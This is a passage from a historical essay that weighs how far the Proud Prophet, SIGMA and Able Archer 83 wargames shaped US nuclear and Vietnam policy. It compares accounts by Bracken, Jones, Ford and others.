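The same chapter describes a nuclear crisis between Israel and Iran as one continuous game, with angry players and quoted remarks, but Bracken introduces it as a "generic synthesis of several games". A vivid, orderly narrative from him is therefore not necessarily a record of a single sequence of events, although nothing suggests that he combined Proud Prophet with other games.

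The accounts also disagree about how abruptly the war escalated. Jones cites Karber's observation that the Soviets met limited strikes with massive retaliation. In the step-by-step version, which also comes partly from Karber, Red first replied in kind, both sides escalated level by level, and Blue, not Red, ordered the general response. If Red retaliated massively at once, the first limited strike was the fatal mistake, but if the two sides escalated in steps, either might have stopped at several points.

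Later versions are more extreme. A blog post, *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, quotes a book passage in which Bracken recalls one simulated scenario after another, with and without China or Britain, all ending in total nuclear war. Jones, however, describes one continuous war. A series of games with the same ending would be much better evidence than one, but a series would be hard to fit into 12 days of real-time play. In the passage, the United States, Russia and Europe are also totally destroyed, which goes further than Jones's account of the strikes.

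### One game, played by Americans

Even if the witnesses' account is entirely accurate, it describes only one run of the game, which cannot show how often the same plans would end in general nuclear war. Jones says the result was no aberration and cites games in 2004 and 2018 with similar outcomes, but he does not say how many games ended differently.

Some wargames have suggested that escalation can be limited. The Heritage Foundation (2026) concluded from a game about Taiwan, and from AI simulations based on it, that theatre nuclear use would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange. In Bracken's composite Middle East crisis, the players expected deadlier weapons to speed up Israel's attacks, but the Israeli team slowed down and kept its navy away from the Lebanese coast because it feared where escalation might lead. American officials in the politico-military games of the 1960s also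 usually held back from using nuclear weapons.

Jones infers from the Red team's behaviour that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The game could not show this, since no Soviet official took part. Red behaved as American experts thought the Soviets would, so Blue was surprised by what other Americans believed about the Soviets. At most, the game exposed a contradiction inside the US government, whose war plans assumed the enemy would stop even though its own specialists did not stop when they played that enemy.

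The finding about signals is more reliable. The players on both teams were American officials with similar training, and they still misread one another. Real American and Soviet leaders would have had less in common, so they would probably have found it harder to read each other's signals.

Control's influence is hard to assess because the released report does not show its rulings. Schelling's team judged the effects of each side's actions, and small differences in those judgements could have changed what the players did next. For example, if Control had ruled that the first nuclear shells failed to stabilise the front, Blue might have escalated sooner or asked for terms. Schelling had also told Weinberger in advance that senior leaders were unprepared for such a crisis. According to Bracken, Weinberger's main lesson from the game was that they were "woefully unprepared".

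That match does not show that Schelling steered the play. Bracken argues that free-form games are hard to rig because teams make moves nobody anticipated. But the designers did choose the starting point. A biological attack on an allied capital had already happened, so the players were deep in a war before Blue considered using a nuclear weapon.

Nobody in the game was in danger of dying. Bracken insists that the emotions in such games are real, and he has seen people lose their tempers during the coffee breaks. But anger at a colleague is very different from the fear of losing one's family and country within the hour. Real fear might make leaders stop sooner or strike first, and we cannot learn which from a game.

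Weinberger had agreed to play partly to find out how the war plans would work in a crisis. That gave him a reason to carry them through to the last stage, whereas in a real war he would have had strong reasons not to.

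## Did the games change policy?

Seven weeks after SIGMA I-64, Under Secretary of State George Ball used the game to argue against bombing North Vietnam. In his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)* of late May 1964, he asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when "a recently played war game" had shown that they were ineffective. Colleagues had told Ball that the game was crudely played and that the 60 days it covered were too short, but he did not find these answers wholly satisfactory.

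The complaint about time was reasonable, since a two-move game cannot show what a year of bombing would do. But the plan relied on fear of further damage to change Hanoi's mind, so Hanoi should have shown some sign of wavering early. The real bombing lasted more than three years without stopping the flow of men and supplies.

Ball's letter is the clearest case of a SIGMA result entering the policy debate, though the game probably did not form his opinion. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was present at SIGMA I-64, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Ball had helped to study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany. Ford traces much of the material for Ball's later papers to a group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department, which had concluded in March, before the game, that bombing would not work.

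In October Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a 67-page critique of the policy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists its four options: carry on as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. According to Ball, Rusk and Bundy treated the paper as a diversion from the question of how to win.

John McCone is a weaker example of the games' influence. Schneider and Ganz say the games reduced both his and Ball's confidence in bombing. But McCone had written a month before SIGMA I-64 that bombing the North would not win the war in the South, and six weeks after the game he urged that any attack "go in hard". He disliked war games and attended only one session of SIGMA II-64. Ford records that by April 1965 McCone was warning that the planned air strikes were too modest to make Hanoi give way, so any doubts the games gave him about air power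 did not last.

Some lower-ranking players did draw the expected lesson. After SIGMA I-64, Ford and another CIA officer wrote to McCone that most of the insurgents' strength came from within South Vietnam, so even cutting off the North would not guarantee victory. They received no reply. According to Schneider's remarks to the Hoover Institution panel, a State Department official who had played in the series warned William Bundy, the assistant secretary for the region and McGeorge's brother, in February 1965 that fear of more bombing was unlikely to make Hanoi give in.

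Other players rejected the results. At the critique that closed SIGMA I-64, General LeMay furiously charged that someone had rigged the game. McGeorge Bundy thought the results were too pessimistic. McNamara objected that the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. LeMay had a point, since the players had not tested the heavy blow he wanted. McNamara's objection is harder to defend, because graduated pressure was itself a theory about how North Vietnam's leaders would feel about losing more.

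### Did President Johnson know?

The games' final reports reached cabinet officials, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. An older newspaper article, Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), seems to contradict them. Citing Robert Johnson, the head of the State Department group, it reported that the president had "probably" read the results of a study that included the game.

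That is weak evidence about the game. Robert Johnson had only been assured that his report was read "at the highest levels", and he had submitted it in March, before either SIGMA game of 1964. Kempster also dates the game to late summer and puts General Wheeler in charge of the North Vietnamese team, although Wheeler played on the Blue team that September. Kempster may have merged the two games.

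Johnson may have known the results even though no written record shows that he did. He made many decisions over informal Tuesday lunches with McNamara and McGeorge Bundy. Bundy had played in the games and could have briefly described them to him, probably unfavorably.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Schneider's main explanation is rivalry between the armed services, which Johnson and McNamara used to keep the Joint Chiefs from influencing decisions about Vietnam. H. R. McMaster, a retired general and historian on the Hoover Institution panel, cites a recorded telephone call in which McNamara told Johnson he was taking a "divide and conquer approach" with the chiefs. McNamara let the Navy keep control of the Pacific command and expected its support on Vietnam in return. Johnson offered the Marine Corps a larger force.

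Schneider also suggests that the games kept the chiefs busy while Johnson put off a decision until after the election. William Bundy later called the planning of early 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pushed the president into action. But he was describing the planning as a whole, and the chiefs' own staff ran the games. There is better evidence that senior officials neglected the games than that they used them as a deliberate diversion. In 1965, they cut a briefing on SIGMA II-65 from a few hours to 30 minutes, and the game's director spent three paragraphs of his report complaining about it.

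Service rivalry may have mattered in a simpler way, in that no service stood to gain by taking the games' findings to the president. The Air Force wanted heavier bombing and the Marines wanted to expand, but the games suggested that neither bombing nor more troops would bring a quick victory.

Another explanation, supported by the dates, is that officials had largely made up their minds before they played. Each of the three main games on escalation followed soon after an important decision.

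| Decision | Game that followed |
|---|---|
| 17 March 1964: Johnson orders preparations to bomb the North at 30 days' notice | SIGMA I-64, 6–9 April |
| 7 September 1964: a White House meeting agrees that air attacks are "inevitable", probably from early 1965 | SIGMA II-64, 8–17 September |
| 21–22 July 1965: Johnson holds his main meetings on sending more troops | SIGMA II-65, from 26 July |

These decisions could all have been reversed. In November 1964, Johnson turned down a proposal to bomb and instead asked a group under William Bundy to draw up options. The group compared reprisal raids, a "fast squeeze" of intense bombing and a "slow squeeze" of gradual strikes. Its intelligence panel doubted that air strikes would work, but the final report left out this dissent. Ford concludes that clearer warnings would not have helped, because committed policymakers already had fixed estimates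 of their own.

But those policymakers also faced a problem that the games did not solve. SIGMA I-64 left Blue with two choices. It could expand the war and risk Chinese intervention, or back down and lose credibility. Robert Johnson admitted that his own group had found no strategy that would prevent a communist victory. Officials expected a negotiated settlement to lead quickly to a communist victory, which they were not prepared to accept. In the same letter to Rusk, Ball asked whether they were proposing to attack the North merely because they could not "think of anything else to do".

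This explanation fits Johnson best. On 30 December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon that he had never felt "this war will be won from the air" and was ready to send many more Americans to fight on the ground. He already doubted bombing, so he did not need the SIGMA games for that warning. To change his mind, the players would have had to persuade him that losing South Vietnam was better than a long war, and most of the games started from the opposite assumption.

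### The claims for Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet did not have the same trouble reaching top officials, because Weinberger and General Vessey were secretly playing. Bracken credits the game with large effects. According to Frank Jones in War Room, Bracken says the two men found many of the strategic ideas, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons, irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and that these were "immediately thrown out". Bracken also links the game to a softening of the administration's rhetoric. An anonymous web page titled *Proud Prophet* adds that Vessey spent years removing nuclear options from the war plans and building up conventional forces.

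Reagan's rhetoric had begun to soften more than a year before Proud Prophet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), he told a press conference in March 1982 that "everybody would be a loser" in a nuclear war. In April he said that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983, three months before the simulated fighting in Proud Prophet began, he announced a programme to defend the country against missiles, in the hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

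Written policy was moving the other way. In March 1982 Weinberger signed a 125-page Defense Guidance, a secret document setting the Pentagon's goals for the next five-year plan. It required the United States to keep nuclear weapons in reserve throughout a war and, if deterrence failed, to force an early end to the fighting on favourable terms. In May Reagan approved a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". Richard Halloran, who wrote the magazine article, revealed the guidance in the *New York Times* that month.

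The leak caused an uproar. Late that summer Weinberger wrote to 30 American and 40 foreign publications to deny that the administration was planning a long nuclear war, while insisting that its forces had to be able to survive one. Because the administration's rhetoric differed from its planning, softer language is poor evidence of a change in policy, whatever prompted that language.

Doubts about limited nuclear war also predated Proud Prophet. General Jones, who had helped set up the group that created the game, said publicly in 1982 that he saw little chance of keeping a nuclear war limited or protracted. He also warned that preparing for a long one could become a "bottomless pit" for money. The game may have vividly demonstrated to Weinberger what his chief military adviser already believed.

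### Launch on warning and first use

The claim about launch on warning is doubtful if it means that the United States gave up the option. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces the practice to American war plans, in which planners classed Soviet and Chinese missile bases, airfields and command centres as "time urgent" targets. The ability to strike these targets as soon as warning arrived became a lasting high priority. Dropping the option would therefore have meant changing how the plans treated their most important targets.

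In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack but to keep the ability to do it, so the armed forces still had the option decades later. The policy could have changed temporarily in the 1980s, but no released document shows that it did.

NATO also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first after Proud Prophet. In the spring of 1982, McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and two other former officials had urged the alliance to consider renouncing that option. The political guidelines NATO adopted in 1986 still allowed a selective first strike, and further strikes if that one failed to restore deterrence. The allies did not declare nuclear weapons "truly weapons of last resort" until 1990, when the Warsaw Pact was collapsing.

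Bracken's claim may still be true in a narrower sense. Proud Prophet tested rival ideas from inside and outside the government. Weinberger could have rejected launch on warning as the basis of American strategy while keeping it among the president's options. Rejecting a proposal that had never become policy would leave little trace in official documents.

The claim about Vessey is the hardest to check, because the war plans remain secret. He plausibly wanted stronger conventional forces. But the game's objectives, written before anyone played, stressed conventional options and mobilisation. If the plans later moved in that direction, the game may have reinforced an existing preference.

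### Able Archer 83

In Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the same steps that had led to disaster in Proud Prophet five months earlier. Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, so no troops moved.

*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013) published a summary of the exercise by NATO's military headquarters. The script opened with three days of imaginary war, during which Orange, the stand-in for the Warsaw Pact, used chemical weapons. On the first day of the exercise, NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear use. The alliance then fired a limited number of nuclear weapons at fixed targets in Eastern Europe. Orange kept advancing, so the commander requested a second round, received approval on 10 November and carried it out the next morning. The exercise ended on schedule.

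NATO drills that ended with approval for nuclear use tested whether a request reached the right people and whether their answer got back in time. Headquarters had to practise this procedure for as long as NATO kept the nuclear option, whatever its leaders thought of using it. NATO's exercise in March 1983, before Proud Prophet, had ended with approval for nuclear use. The same ending in a later exercise therefore does not show that NATO had learned nothing from the game.

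In Able Archer, Orange had to continue after the first strike for anyone to practise approving the second. The first strike's failure is therefore not evidence that NATO had accepted Proud Prophet's lesson either.

Before the exercise began, the supreme commander reduced the amount of nuclear fighting in it, but this may not have been a sign of new caution. Nate Jones found no stated reason for the decision in the Air Force's report, while NATO's summary attributes the reduction to a scenario that started at a low level of crisis. An Air Force telegram had already noted a shift towards a lower level of nuclear play in December 1982, six months before Proud Prophet.

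### What changed Reagan's tone?

Public opinion best explains the change in 1982. Reagan's officials had talked openly about fighting a nuclear war, and he began to distance himself from such talk once it caused a backlash. Talk of winning a nuclear war also made it harder for his administration to get the money it needed from Congress for new missiles and bombers, and the permission it needed from European allies to station missiles on their territory.

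Reagan's softer approach to the Soviet Union came later, around the beginning of 1984, and has other possible causes. One is a November 1983 briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he described in his diary as sobering. Weinberger and Vessey were with him and may have told him what had happened in Proud Prophet, but there is no record that they did.

Another possible cause is the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. A 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisory board, released by the National Security Archive (2016), concluded that Soviet leaders had been "genuinely worried" by the exercise. The Soviets made more than 36 intelligence flights around it and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would fire them. Reagan called the events "really scary" when he heard about them. He later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet officials feared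 an American first strike.

Historians dispute how close the two sides came to war. Senior NATO participants interviewed in 2006 remembered no scare. Marshal Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet general staff, said in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war, though he had thought at the time that the Americans might start one.

Reagan's belief that the Soviets were afraid mattered more to his change of tone than Proud Prophet did. In March 1984 he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only "huffing and puffing". That fear resembled Proud Prophet's finding about misread signals, but Reagan did not need the game to discover it, because real Soviet behaviour had raised the question.

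### What Weinberger learned

There is better evidence that Proud Prophet affected Weinberger personally than that it changed policy. He had spent two years defending the need to prepare for a long nuclear war, and in the game he had to work through the decisions such a war would require. Bracken reports that Weinberger came away feeling unprepared, which fits that experience, although this is Bracken's account and not Weinberger's.

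In War Room, Frank Jones argues that the deepest learning happens in individuals, and that an organisation changes its habits only when people in authority push it to. Bracken is more optimistic. In his Macmillan chapter, he describes games as a way for organisations to learn, because they bring together agencies that otherwise communicate only through official channels. He also thinks policy often shifts through small steps, such as the choice of a game's subject or the wording of a staff paper, before any formal decision.

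Secrecy limited that kind of learning in Proud Prophet. Most players did not know that Weinberger was making the decisions. The report stayed classified for almost three decades, so officials who had not taken part would have had trouble learning from it.

Weinberger had the authority to push for change. He remained secretary of defence until 1987, and Vessey was chairman until 1985, so both had time to revise guidance and war plans. A later version of the Defense Guidance would show whether Weinberger dropped the demand for forces able to fight a long nuclear war. Historians would need the war plans from before and after June 1983 to test the claim about Vessey.
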